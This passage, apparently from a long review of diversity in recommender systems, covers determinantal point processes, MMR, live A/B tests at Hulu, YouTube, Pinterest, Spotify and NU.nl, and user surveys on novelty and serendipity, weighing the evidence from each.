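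Greedy selection can miss the best slate. For example, if there are two slots, and the comic western has a quality of 1 while the comedy and the western have 0.95 each, the greedy method takes the comic western first and can then reach a determinant of at most 0.45. The comedy and the western together would have scored 0.81. The method has only weak theoretical guarantees here, but researchers keep using it because it has done well in practice.

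It can also be slow, because a simple version calculates a new determinant for every candidate at every step. Chen and colleagues avoid this by storing one number for each candidate, the factor by which adding it would multiply the current determinant. In the geometric picture, this is the squared length of the part of the candidate's arrow that lies outside the space the chosen items already span. Each time the algorithm adds an item to the list, it reduces each remaining candidate's number by the amount that item covers. Before anything is chosen, report B's number is 0.9025 and C's is 0.64. Once A is on the list, B's falls to 0.17 and C's only to 0.63, so the algorithm picks C next.

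The shortcut gives exactly the same slate as ordinary greedy selection. Filling *N* slots from *M* candidates takes time proportional to *N*²*M*, and in tests on artificial data the method ran about 100 times faster than an earlier exact version. Another group's approximate method had given a threefold speedup with a small loss of accuracy. For long feeds, where users attend to only a few items at a time, a second version requires diversity only among neighbouring items, such as any ten in a row.

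A plain DPP has no equivalent of λ, so the researchers added one. Their version maximizes

$$\theta \sum_{i \in S} r_i + (1-\theta) \log \det(s_S)$$

where $s_S$ is the table of similarities for the slate and θ is the weight on relevance. They tested it on Netflix film ratings and on song plays from the Million Song Dataset, with one hidden item per user. On the Netflix data, accuracy was best at a θ of about 0.7, so some diversity improved the predictions even by the usual standard. The DPP offered a better trade-off between accuracy and diversity than MMR on both datasets. A rival method based on coverage did best of all on films and worst on songs. The DPP took 0.7 milliseconds per slate on average, compared with 0.2 for MMR and 120 for the coverage method on the Netflix data.

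Chen, Zhang and Zhou did this work at the streaming service Hulu, and they also ran a four-week A/B test in a film recommender. One group, 5% of users, saw the eight films with the highest relevance scores. Two more groups of the same size saw eight films chosen by MMR or by the DPP:

| Method | Titles watched | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|
| MMR | +0.84% | +0.86% |
| DPP | +1.33% | +1.52% |

The researchers list these gains without margins of error, so it is hard to know how much of the DPP's lead over MMR is noise. They also describe tuning the DPP's weight carefully but describe no such tuning for MMR. Still, both groups watched more than the group with the highest-scoring films. If diversity simply traded off against engagement, they would have watched less.

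### Learning the kernel from what users choose

In *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues at YouTube (2018) went further and learned the DPP itself from user behaviour. Many systems use hand-written rules to spread similar items out, such as a limit on how many videos from one channel can appear together. The researchers considered such rules a poor model of how much variety users want, so they trained a DPP on examples of user preferences and served it with an approximate selection algorithm. On live homepage traffic, they found substantial increases in both short-term and long-term engagement.

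Gillenwater, who worked on the YouTube paper, explains with other colleagues how such training usually works. The log contains past slates and, for each one, the items the user clicked on or watched. Under a DPP, the probability that a user shown slate *S* engages with exactly the items in *E* is

$$P(E \mid S) = \frac{\det(L_E)}{\det(L_S + I)}$$

where *I* is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training adjusts the kernel until the observed choices are as probable as possible. With the kernel from the crash reports, a reader shown A and B opens both 6% of the time, and a reader shown A and C opens both 19% of the time. If the log showed readers opening A and B together more often than that, training would tend to lower their similarity or raise their quality scores.

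Learning every entry of the kernel separately is difficult. *Expectation-Maximization for Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2014) notes that researchers had mostly learned a few weights instead, and presents a method for learning the full kernel. On a product recommendation task, this method fit unseen data up to 16.5% better than a simpler one.

Gillenwater and colleagues also found a mismatch between how platforms train these models and how they use them. The training data record which items people pick from a slate. But the usual selection rule chooses the set with the highest probability under the full kernel, which is the set a user would be most likely to pick if shown the entire catalogue. They propose choosing the slate with the highest expected number of engagements instead. The expected number is 0.73 for A and B and 0.89 for A and C, so the two rules agree here. They differ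 when the kernel has few features. In the film example, the new rule picks one film of each kind, while the old rule scores every slate zero. The paper does not compare the two rules on real users, which would have required a live system.

Pinterest's experience suggests why the long-term result at YouTube matters. When Pinterest removed the diversity step from its feed, users saved more items on the first day but fewer than before by the second week, according to *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (He, He and colleagues, 2026). In a test that removed the DPP, which Pinterest had introduced in 2021, time spent fell by over 2% after the first week. The engineers add that the feedback loop through the training data then narrows later recommendations further.

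### A public service that accepted fewer clicks

The French government's pass Culture app gives young people credit for books, cinema, concerts and other cultural activities. One of its aims is to broaden their tastes, but users spend much of the credit on books and cinema. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, tried to change this with a DPP that selected 60 items from the 1,000 best candidates. They measured similarity with a language model's representation of each item's title and description.

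Their DPP draws a slate at random, with probability proportional to its determinant, so a user who refreshes the page sees something new. The researchers chose this because greedy selection always gives a new user the same first slate, which limits what the platform can learn. However, a random draw sometimes picks near-duplicates. If the system draws two of the three crash reports, it shows A and C 46% of the time, B and C 42%, and the near-duplicates A and B 12%. Greedy selection would show A and C every time.

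In a ten-day test with about 400,000 users, one group got the existing recommender and another got the DPP with personal quality scores. A third got a DPP that gave all 1,000 candidates the same quality score, so that only their dissimilarity counted. The researchers measured diversity by the volume of the slate and by how new each item was to the user, scored up to 6.5 points. For instance, an item in a new category earned 2.5 points, and one at a new type of venue earned 2.

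| Recommender | Click rate | Volume, relative to existing | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 0.54% | 1 | 3.13 |
| DPP, personal quality scores | 0.34% | 12 | 3.51 |
| DPP, equal quality scores | 0.29% | 15.8 | 3.59 |

The personalized DPP cut clicks by 37% and raised the points score by 12%. Dropping the personal scores lost about another 15% of clicks and added only 2% to the points score, so personalization was worth keeping. Volume rose twelvefold, but that takes a rise of only about 4% in each item's factor, because volume is the product of one factor for each of the 60 items.

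Ibrahim and colleagues call the DPP promising for discovery, despite some loss of short-term engagement. But both diversity measures describe what the app recommended. A teenager who sees a play on the home page and scrolls past it has not broadened their habits, and because clicks fell by over a third, users may have discovered less than before. The researchers would need to count first bookings in new categories to settle the question.

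DPPs raised viewing at Hulu and lowered clicks at pass Culture, but the two systems differed in almost every other respect. Hulu's system filled eight slots, measured similarity from viewing behaviour, and used a carefully tuned weight on quality. The pass Culture system filled 60 slots at random and measured similarity from text. The researchers had not yet tuned its weight on quality but planned to do so next.

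### What counts as similar

All these algorithms take the similarity measure as given, and changing it can change which items they choose. If a different measure scored the similarity of reports A and B at 0.1 instead of 0.9, perhaps because one is an eyewitness account and the other a technical analysis, their determinant would rise from 0.17 to 0.89 and they would become the best pair. Wilhelm and colleagues warn that a DPP can easily make recommendations seem worse to users if its definition of diversity does not match theirs.

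Many systems measure similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 means that two items point in opposite directions. A DPP would treat such a pair, the most different possible, as duplicates, because two opposite arrows lie on the same line and enclose no area. Chen and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the similarities to run from 0 to 1.

Pinterest has repeatedly changed how it measures similarity between items. Its 2021 DPP relied mainly on category labels, such as fashion or cooking, and on a learned measure of how items are connected on the site. In early 2025 the company replaced the DPP with sliding spectrum decomposition, which tracks the main themes among recent items in the feed and penalizes candidates from themes that have already taken up a lot of space. The new method ran faster and also let engineers compare images and text, so the system could keep pictures that look alike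 but have different labels apart in the feed. In late 2025 they added a hierarchical code for each item's meaning, because the existing measures did not always produce stable categories.

The same company has used a DPP for a different kind of diversity. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes its effort to show people with a range of skin tones in search results and recommendations. A slate that does this could still consist of ten nearly identical dresses. For related fashion and wedding items, the team compared a DPP with a simpler re-ranking method for four weeks in 2022, then gave the DPP to all users. Across the project, diversity rose significantly, with neutral or positive effects on the measures of usefulness. The team also had to diversify candidate generation, since re-ranking can only choose among the items that reach it.

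Some researchers doubt that item similarity is the right starting point, and *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) proposes diversifying by what the user came to do instead. Offline tests are little help in choosing a similarity measure, because researchers often score the results with the same similarities that the algorithm used, as Chen and colleagues did. Doing well on such a test shows that a DPP can spread items out by the chosen measure, but it doesn't show whether users see the difference.

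### Who sets the weight

These algorithms also have to be given the balance between relevance and diversity, and a value that works in one system may not suit another. If the crash reports' relevance were scored out of 5 instead of 1, the scores would be 5, 4.75 and 4, and MMR with λ = 0.7 would now rank the near-duplicate second. With the original scores, MMR ranks the near-duplicate second only when λ exceeds about 0.84, while Chen and colleagues' version of the DPP does so only when θ exceeds about 0.92.

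Designers could choose the weight that gives the best accuracy, but they diversified because accuracy was a flawed standard. They could instead choose the weight that gives the most engagement in an A/B test, but the choice may then depend on when they measure it. Pinterest would have chosen no diversity based on its first-day result and some diversity based on its second-week result. Goldstein and Carbonell let the searcher choose, since the searcher knows whether the task is to survey a subject or to pursue one story, but most recommenders don't offer this control.

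*Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (Réda, Rigaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that aims to learn how much weight to give diversity for each user. After each batch of recommendations, it raises the weight if the user responded well to varied items and lowers it if not. It needs no earlier data on the user, and it can adapt when someone wants more variety one week and less the next. It also compares new items with those the user has already seen, because a varied batch is less useful if it repeats earlier recommendations. The researchers had no live users to test it on, so they used responses simulated by a model trained on past ratings. Because the system learns from immediate reactions, it would tend to reduce diversity for users who come to appreciate it only later.

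## What users say in studies and surveys

Researchers also ask people directly what they think of their recommendations.

### How much variety readers wanted

Over three weeks, Ziegler and colleagues surveyed 2,125 members of BookCrossing, a website for exchanging books. Each member judged a list of ten books based on their own ratings. Half the lists came from item-based collaborative filtering and half from a user-based version, which finds readers with similar tastes and recommends what they liked. The researchers made both kinds of list at six levels of diversification, from none to 90%.

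The percentage is the weight on dissimilarity. To fill each place after the first, the algorithm uses two rankings of the candidates, one by predicted appeal and one by dissimilarity to the books already chosen. It picks the book with the lowest weighted average of the two positions. At 40%, a book that is eighth for appeal and second for dissimilarity gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, which beats the 9.8 of a book that is third for appeal and twentieth for dissimilarity. Because the rule uses positions, rescaling the predicted scores doesn't change the list, whereas with MMR it can.

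As the researchers expected, accuracy fell. In an offline test, precision and recall dropped for both kinds of list, most steeply between 20% and 40% diversification, and the members in the survey also rated the individual books lower. But their satisfaction with item-based lists as a whole rose until diversification reached 40%. It then declined, and at 90% it was lower than with no diversification. For user-based lists, diversification had no measurable effect on satisfaction.

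The evidence for the peak is fairly weak. The differences were significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%, and the average ratings for all twelve kinds of list lay between 3 and 3.6 on a five-point scale. Diversification may also have helped mainly by correcting a fault in item-based lists, which the researchers suspected were especially prone to the all-Hesse problem. Without diversification, item-based lists satisfied readers slightly less than user-based ones, but at 30% to 40% diversification they satisfied readers more. Small changes were enough to produce this improvement, since diversification of up to 40% replaced no more than three of the ten books on average.

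Beyond that point, readers seem to have stopped noticing the extra variety. They rated how broad a range of their interests the list covered, and scores for item-based lists jumped at 30% and then barely moved, although the measured similarity between the books kept falling. The researchers suggest that people perceive variety only up to a point, or that readers who disliked the books also gave the range lower scores.

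### Unfamiliar films are hard to judge

In *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms* (2014), Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues asked users of MovieLens, the film website that Steck's ratings came from, to compare lists from three common collaborative filtering algorithms. The users judged which list was more novel, diverse, accurate, personalized and satisfying, and then chose an algorithm for future use. Satisfaction rose with perceived diversity, fell with perceived novelty, and predicted which algorithm users chose.

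Novelty may be a problem partly because people cannot easily judge a film they don't know. Jannach, Lerche and Jugovac (2015), in *Item Familiarity Effects in User-Centric Evaluations of Recommender Systems*, gave each of 96 online participants recommendations from one of five algorithms and asked which of the films they already knew. The group that received a list of popular films, the same for everyone, thought the recommendations matched their tastes better than any other group did. Participants already knew about 94% of the films recommended by this method and by another that favours popular films.

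A matrix factorization method had predicted ratings best in an offline test, but about half of its recommendations were unfamiliar to participants, and people liked its lists less. Its typical error was 1.99 for films the participants had seen and 4.55 for those they had not. The algorithm may have been worse at predicting ratings for unseen films, but participants rated those films from a description and might have rated them differently after watching. Jannach and colleagues warn that laboratory studies of unknown items may therefore reveal little about how useful a system is in practice.

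The BookCrossing survey had a similar weakness. Members rated their interest in each book from 1 to 4, and the researchers recorded a 5 if the member had already read it, so familiar books could raise a list's average rating.

### Pleasant surprises on Taobao

A much larger survey than the MovieLens one found a more favourable result for novelty. In *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019) surveyed users of the Chinese shopping app Mobile Taobao and analysed answers from 2,348 of the 3,039 participants. Each participant saw one recommended product, with its picture, price and a short description, and rated nine statements about it on a five-point scale. The statement for serendipity was "The item recommended to me is a pleasant surprise." The researchers could ask about serendipity directly because Chinese has an everyday word, *jingxi*,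 that combines the characters for surprise and joy.

They then estimated how strongly each answer predicted the others:

| Predictor | Serendipity | Satisfaction | Intention to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | 0.369 | 0.275 | 0.232 |
| Relevance | 0.264 | 0.273 | 0.228 |
| Unexpectedness | 0.234 | – | – |
| Novelty | 0.181 | 0.075 | – |
| Serendipity | | 0.305 | 0.161 |
| Satisfaction | | | 0.314 |

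The weights are in standard deviations. A person whose serendipity score was one standard deviation higher (about 1.5 points) had a satisfaction score about 0.3 standard deviations higher (0.35 points), if their other answers were the same. The direct weight of novelty on satisfaction is small, but novel products also came as a pleasant surprise more often. Including these indirect effects doubles the weight of novelty to about 0.15.

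The paper describes these links as causal, but each person gave all the answers at once, and someone who likes a product may agree with every favourable statement about it. The comparison of algorithms is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to them. One algorithm showed everyone the most-clicked product, and the other three used versions of collaborative filtering designed for relevance, novelty or serendipity. The researchers ranked all 2,348 answers to each question from lowest to highest and averaged the ranks for each group. If the algorithms made no difference, every average would be close to 1,175.

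| Algorithm | Relevance | Unexpectedness | Serendipity | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-clicked product | 1,048 | 1,301 | 1,062 | 1,013 |
| Aimed at relevance | 1,169 | 1,178 | 1,143 | 1,155 |
| Aimed at novelty | 1,130 | 1,102 | 1,183 | 1,184 |
| Aimed at serendipity | 1,346 | 1,122 | 1,306 | 1,340 |

Shoppers rated the most-clicked product the most unexpected and the least satisfying. The serendipity version satisfied them most, but they found its products more relevant and better timed, not more unexpected, than those of the other two personalized versions. Its success is therefore weak evidence that shoppers want to be surprised and better evidence that they like a well-chosen product.

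Later clicks also favoured the serendipity version. Over 17% of the people who saw a product from that version clicked on it again later that day, compared with 6.1% for the novelty version, 1% for the relevance version and none for the most-clicked product. The researchers caution that the recommendation did not necessarily cause these visits. They also gave everyone a curiosity test, and the serendipity version satisfied people significantly more than the other personalized versions only in the more curious half.

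### Why the studies disagree about novelty

Another MovieLens survey found no clear link between novelty and satisfaction. *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback* (Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues, 2018) asked 475 users about films they had recently rated at least 3.5 stars out of 5. It covered the least popular of these films for each user, which the user was more likely to have discovered through the site.

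| Survey | What counted as novel | What people judged | Link with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekstrand and colleagues, MovieLens | films the user would not have thought to consider | lists of recommendations | negative |
| Chen and colleagues, Taobao | a product the user agreed was "novel" | one product, before buying | slightly positive |
| Kotkov and colleagues, MovieLens | films the user discovered through the site, or watched partly because of it | films they had watched and liked | none found |

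The wording probably explains some of the disagreement. Shoppers who call a product novel may mean it as praise, whereas people who say they would not have thought to consider a film may not want to see it. The Taobao researchers mention this possibility and add that people may want different things from films and from shopping.

When people answer also matters. A survey about a list of recommendations can record the risk users see in an unfamiliar film, but not the enjoyment that may follow once they watch it. Kotkov and colleagues asked users after they had watched the films, but only about films they had liked, so the study left out novel films that turned out badly. They write that ideally they would have asked the same users about a film's novelty before they watched it and about its quality afterwards. They decided against this because few MovieLens users keep a list of films to watch,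 and those lists mostly contain films the users already expect to enjoy.

Definitions of serendipity cause similar problems. Kotkov and colleagues combined two definitions of novelty with four of unexpectedness to make eight kinds of serendipity. For seven of the eight, users were more likely to report that a serendipitous film had broadened their preferences, but none of the eight significantly affected satisfaction. When users had not expected to enjoy a film, which was one kind of unexpectedness, the odds of a higher satisfaction rating were about 60% lower, even though all the users had given the film a good rating. *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), which draws on interviews with 17 people, says that inconsistent definitions make such studies hard to compare.

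### The same films with different explanations

How a system presents its recommendations can affect what people choose, even if the recommendations stay the same. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested this in *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (2026), with 100 online participants and a film recommender that used a language model to converse. Each participant received 12 films, six from genres they had said they liked and six from other genres. For half the participants, a single simulated character who closely resembled them explained the films. The other half heard from three characters, one who resembled them only in age and gender, one only in film tastes and one only in personality. Participants discussed the films, put some on a watchlist and rated at least three.

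| Measure | One character | Three characters |
|---|---|---|
| Genre diversity of chosen films | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Perceived novelty (out of 5) | 3.72 | 4.09 |
| Perceived diversity (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Average rating (out of 5) | 3.97 | 3.88 |

The researchers measured genre diversity by Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of chosen films in genre *i*. *H* is 0 if all the films belong to one genre, 0.69 for an even split between two and 1.10 for an even split between three. The three characters raised genre diversity significantly, while perceived diversity, perceived accuracy and ratings did not change significantly.

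It is unclear whether each person's choices became more varied or only the group's as a whole. The paper describes the entropy score as a measure of the whole group's choices, but analyses it as if each participant had a separate score. When the researchers calculated diversity from each person's own selections, they found no significant difference between the two designs. Diversity may have risen across the group while staying about the same for individuals.

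The result for novelty is also uncertain. It is significant in a regression that adjusts for personal characteristics, but a simple comparison of the two averages falls just short of significance at the 5% level. One of the three statements in the novelty score was about pleasant surprises, which the Taobao survey counted as serendipity.

Among people who heard from one character, those who chose more varied genres tended to be older, less sceptical of generative AI and more used to getting recommendations from it. With three characters, these differences almost disappeared. Estimated genre diversity rose by more than 0.4 among 18- to 25-year-olds and hardly changed among people over 50. Personality did not significantly predict genre diversity, but it did affect how people judged the system. When three characters explained the recommendations, agreeable people were more likely to find them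 accurate and conscientious people were less likely to. These patterns need a larger test because the regressions estimated 95 coefficients for only 100 people. Of those coefficients, 13 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about five.

### Liking variety and choosing it

People may also ask for more variety than they turn out to want. Read and Loewenstein (1995) found in *Diversification Bias* that people who choose several things at once for later pick a more varied set than people who choose each one just before consuming it. In an experiment with audio tracks in *Which Is Better* (2001), participants were more likely to pick a varied set when they chose both tracks together, even though they liked the less varied sets most. Someone who approves of a varied list of ten books could be making the same mistake. But a reader who will pick only one book from the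 list may still benefit from its variety, as in the model of Peng and colleagues.

Behaviour on working systems gives similar reasons for caution. In *Beyond Centralization* (2026), users of a recommender could switch on a more diverse ranking. They clicked on 62.07% of recommendations with the diverse ranking and 65.37% with the standard one, though the paper reports that they valued having the choice. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2015), 25% of users tried a feature for switching between algorithms, and most of those settled on one algorithm after a few changes. Measured differences between the lists did not directly predict which algorithm they kept, whereas in the 2014 survey, users' own impressions of the lists' diversity and novelty had helped to predict their choice.

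Most of these surveys also ended too soon to show whether people come to like what they first find strange. The Taobao survey asked about a single product, and the sessions with the simulated characters lasted about 20 minutes. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) followed 110 people for 12 weeks. The participants knew little electronic music or did not particularly like it. Every weekday for four weeks, they listened to a mix of electronic music with either high or low diversity. They answered questions before, during and four weeks after this period. The researchers found that diverse recommendations made listeners more curious and more open to electronic music. But they paid participants to listen, so the study cannot show how many would have kept playing unfamiliar music on their own.

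## Randomized experiments on diversity with live users

Users in an A/B test aren't paid and often don't know they are taking part, so researchers can see what people do with varied recommendations when nobody has asked them to listen. Because users are assigned at random, a lasting difference between groups comes from the system and not from the kind of people who chose it.

### Personalized podcasts on Spotify

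Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied diversity as a side effect of personalization. For two weeks in April and May 2019, Spotify showed a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" to 852,937 premium users in seventeen countries who had never played a podcast on the service. One group saw the most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. The other saw podcasts that a model chose using each person's music history and demographic details. Users stopped seeing the shelf once they played or followed a podcast.

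Personalization raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%. The whole increase came from people who would not otherwise have played a podcast. The share of users who played at least one rose by 36.3%, while those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

The researchers measured individual diversity by the Shannon entropy of each person's listening across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalized group. Because personalization drew in extra listeners who may have had different habits, the researchers also estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either system, and found a fall of 11.3%. Across all users, however, average entropy rose by 21%, because non-listeners have an entropy of 0 and the personalized shelf produced many more listeners.

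For aggregate diversity, they measured how far each listener's mix of categories lay from the average mix:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[1-\cos(\Gamma_j,\bar{\Gamma})\right]^2$$

Here Γ<sub>j</sub> holds the shares of listener *j*'s streams in each category, and $\bar{\Gamma}$ is the average over all *n* listeners. The score is 0 if everyone has the same mix. It rose 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753, so individuals listened more narrowly and became less like one another.

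The experiment changed only the app's home screen, but some of the effects extended to listening that began elsewhere, such as in search or a user's library:

| Effect of personalization | All listening | From the home screen | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams per user | +28.9% | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Individual diversity, listeners only | −11.5% | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Aggregate diversity | +6.0% | +14.0% | no significant change |

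Holtz and colleagues interpret the last column as a sign that recommendations can change what people look for on their own, but some users may have gone back to the same podcast through their library. All the differences shrank quickly after the test ended, and some disappeared. However, two weeks with one shelf is a weak test of what years of personalization would do.

It is also unclear whether the fall in individual diversity was bad for users. Someone who discovers one true-crime series and plays ten episodes has an entropy of 0, while someone who tries three popular shows from different categories and likes none of them scores 1.10. The researchers state that they did not consider whether users were better off. They worry about the fall partly because, in observational data from Spotify, people who listened to more varied content were more likely to stay on the service.

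Other experiments have had mixed results. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2020) found that personalized news could attract more engagement than a human editor's selection, given enough data on the reader, but narrowed what people read. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that recommendations left individual diversity unchanged or raised it and lowered aggregate diversity, much as Fleder and Hosanagar's model had predicted. Holtz and colleagues contrast these results with their own, but Lee and Hosanagar counted product sales, whereas the Spotify team counted categories, and the algorithms and settings also differed. Results can depend on the measure even within one shop. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a result in which collaborative filtering made people view a wider range of products but had no significant effect on the range they bought.

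### Diversifying by intent at YouTube

After reporting higher engagement from a DPP, YouTube's engineers tried to vary recommendations by what a user might want from a visit. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, by Wang and colleagues, describes a final ranking step that starts with a probability for each possible intent. The main test used two intents, exploration (the user wants a channel they have never watched) and familiarity (they want one they know). A model estimates the probabilities from past viewing, the current session and the time of day.

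Suppose the model gives familiarity a probability of 0.6 and exploration 0.4, and the user has a 0.5 chance of enjoying a video that fits the intent and no chance of enjoying one that doesn't. The user then has a 0.3 chance of enjoying a video from a familiar channel and a 0.2 chance of enjoying one from a new channel. If the two videos are otherwise equally good, the one from the familiar channel gets the first position.

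To fill the second position, the system assumes that the user rejected the first video. The user may have wanted a familiar channel but disliked this video, or may have wanted something new. The chance of a rejection was 0.7, so by Bayes' rule the probability of familiarity falls to 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.43, and that of exploration rises to 0.57. A video from a new channel now has the better chance, 0.29 against 0.21, and takes the second position. The system fills each later position the same way, assuming that the user rejected every video above it. As in the model of Peng and colleagues, a later item matters most when the user has rejected the earlier ones.

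(The example departs from the paper in one respect. The paper sets a video's appeal under a matching intent equal to its overall appeal, and with that simplification its own update formula would leave the probability of the intent where it was.)

Real videos differ in quality, so the system ranks each candidate *j* by

$$s_j \left(\sum_v P(v)\, Q(j \mid v)\right)^{\gamma}$$

where *s<sub>j</sub>* is the score from the existing recommender, *P(v)* is the current probability of intent *v*, and *Q(j | v)* is the chance that a user with that intent enjoys the video. The exponent γ sets the strength of the adjustment. YouTube used a γ of about 0.02, which is very gentle. In the example, the new channel's advantage for second place would raise its score by only 0.6%, and even a tenfold advantage would raise it by less than 5%. The step mostly reorders videos that the existing system rates almost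 equally.

In the live test, YouTube's measure of user enjoyment rose by 0.09%, and the number of people using the service on a given day (daily active users) rose by 0.05%. Both gains were statistically significant relative to a control system that already diversified its recommendations and promoted novelty. Users also watched videos on more topics and returned more often to channels they had newly discovered. Because these are changes in what people watched, they are stronger evidence of discovery than the varied home page at pass Culture.

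The engineers then tried several strengths, with γ from 0.005 to 0.04. As γ increased, people watched more topics and more new channels, while the predicted relevance of the recommendations fell. Daily active users peaked at around 0.02. In the BookCrossing survey, satisfaction also peaked at moderate diversification, but YouTube measured whether people came back. The 0.05% gain comes from the best setting, and the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true effect somewhat. Results from two other versions make a fluke less likely. One used a separate intent for each channel and also raised daily active users by 0.05%. The other predicted whether the user wanted a long or a short video and raised enjoyment by 0.06%.

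### Diversity as a by-product of better prediction

Mahajan and colleagues studied Facebook Watch, Meta's video service, without making diversity a separate goal. They compared the existing model's predictions with what users did, and found that the more a video resembled the five above it, the more the model overestimated engagement with it. For instance, a user who likes football may welcome one football clip but skip the sixth in a row.

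A second model used ten extra inputs describing the surrounding feed, such as how similar a video is to those above it and how much their topics overlap. The system fills one position at a time with the video that has the highest predicted engagement, given the videos already placed. To keep the feed fast, it does this in small batches as the user scrolls. In an A/B test, engagement rose by 1.7% and daily active users by 1.5% or 1.6% (the paper gives both figures).

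This method doesn't require choosing a weight for diversity, because it penalizes similarity between videos only to the extent that it reduces engagement. For the same reason, it would miss benefits that appear only later, as they did at Pinterest. The paper also doesn't report how much more varied the feeds became, so the gain may come partly from better predictions that have little to do with variety.

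The effect of Meta's model on daily users is about thirty times that of YouTube's, but this is weak evidence of which method is better because the baselines differed. YouTube added its step to a system that already had a learned diversification method, while Meta compared its model with one that scored each video separately.

Comparing methods on one platform is more useful for choosing between them. *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested several on a short-video service with over 100 million daily users. One method ranked each video by how far its predicted response exceeded the average for its category, so that popular categories did not crowd out the rest. Another was sliding spectrum decomposition, which Pinterest later adopted. These two did better than methods that deliberately tried out new categories. Diversification worked best when the system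 was still ranking hundreds of candidates, before the final re-ranking. Most measures improved, with the largest gain being 4.6%.

### A diversity slider on MovieLens

Academic researchers can test far fewer people, but they can publish everything they measured and ask users about it. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) began with interviews of 17 active MovieLens users. Of the 16 who discussed narrow recommendations, 12 felt that the site had pigeonholed them at some point. Few objected. Of the ten who expressed an attitude, six were neutral and said that narrow or broad recommendations could each be useful.

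The researchers then ran a six-week experiment with 1,859 active users. They grouped all the site's films into 24 clusters. A third of the users got a new row of "broad recommendations" from all 24, another third got the row with a slider for choosing among five levels of diversity, and the rest kept the old page. The researchers also split users at the median by how varied their past ratings were, and followed everyone for three months after removing the new features.

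| | Old page | Broad row | Broad row and slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less varied users: monthly logins, during the test | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Less varied users: monthly logins, afterwards | 4.3 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| More varied users: wishlist additions per login, during the test | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| More varied users: wishlist additions per login, afterwards | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Users with less varied histories logged in more often with either feature, and continued to do so after the features were removed. Users with more varied histories added fewer films to their wishlists, although the difference was significant only for the slider during the test and only for the plain row afterwards. Among these users, those who had seen the plain row also rated films lower afterwards (2.71 on average, compared with 2.94 for the old page), but this difference was just short of significant at the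 5% level. Users with varied histories may have needed less help finding varied films.

In a survey at the end, users with less varied histories were less satisfied with the changes than the others were, even though they had come back more often. People also preferred the plain row to the slider, which they used less than once each on average. They seem to have wanted broader recommendations without having to adjust them.

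The results are fragile, since the researchers compared eight measures across several groups and two periods, and a few differences would reach significance by chance. They report no significant effect on the variety of films people rated. The division of users is also doubtful, because in the three months after the test, the supposedly less varied users rated a more varied set of films than the others under all three designs. A person's past ratings may be a poor guide to how much variety they will want next.

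### News readers who clicked more and noticed nothing

Editors at NU.nl, a free Dutch news site, feared that personalization would narrow the topics people saw. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) tested three remedies there for two weeks in January 2025. A quarter of users were assigned to each remedy, and the remaining quarter to the existing recommender. The first remedy, interleaving, took the best article from each of the site's six topics in turn. The other two started with the ten most relevant articles and repeatedly removed the one most similar to the rest until five remained. One measured similarity by the words in the articles, and the other by a language model's representation of their meaning.

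| Method | Average similarity within a list | Usual number of topics in the top five | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing recommender | 0.17 | 2 | 11.61% |
| Interleaving topics | 0.16 | 5 | 10.74% |
| Comparing words | 0.13 | 2 | 11.62% |
| Comparing meaning | 0.11 | 3 | 11.91% |

The method that compared meaning raised the click rate by 2.6% in relative terms. Interleaving showed readers the most topics but gave them the least reason to click. It showed economics articles to people who never read them, and its articles could still be near-duplicates, since the same celebrity might appear under general news, sport and media. Interleaving and the method that compared words showed about the same amount of sport, but sport's share of clicks was very different between the two. Verachtert and colleagues suggest that interleaving showed sport to everyone, while the other method showed it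 mainly to people who follow it.

In March 2025, readers of a personalized page in the NU.nl app rated its 20 recommendations. In the first week, everyone got recommendations from the diversification method that compared meaning, and in the second, from the existing recommender. On a five-point scale, they rated the diversified list significantly more relevant (3.69 compared with 3.38). They rated it slightly less varied (3.48 compared with 3.67), but this difference narrowly missed significance.

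Readers may judge variety by topic, so two quite different political stories still look like more politics. They could still benefit when something else they want replaces a near-duplicate story. The survey is much weaker evidence than the click test. It compared two weeks instead of two randomly assigned groups, only about 1.5% of the people asked replied, and the page had a tiny share of the site's traffic. But the click test doesn't show whether readers became better informed about a wider range of news.

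### What very small effects mean

YouTube's 0.05% increase is tiny for any one person. At that rate, someone who visits on 20 days a month would visit on one extra day about every eight years. On a service with a billion daily users, the same percentage is half a million more people each day, so a company can reasonably care about the increase even if no user would notice it.

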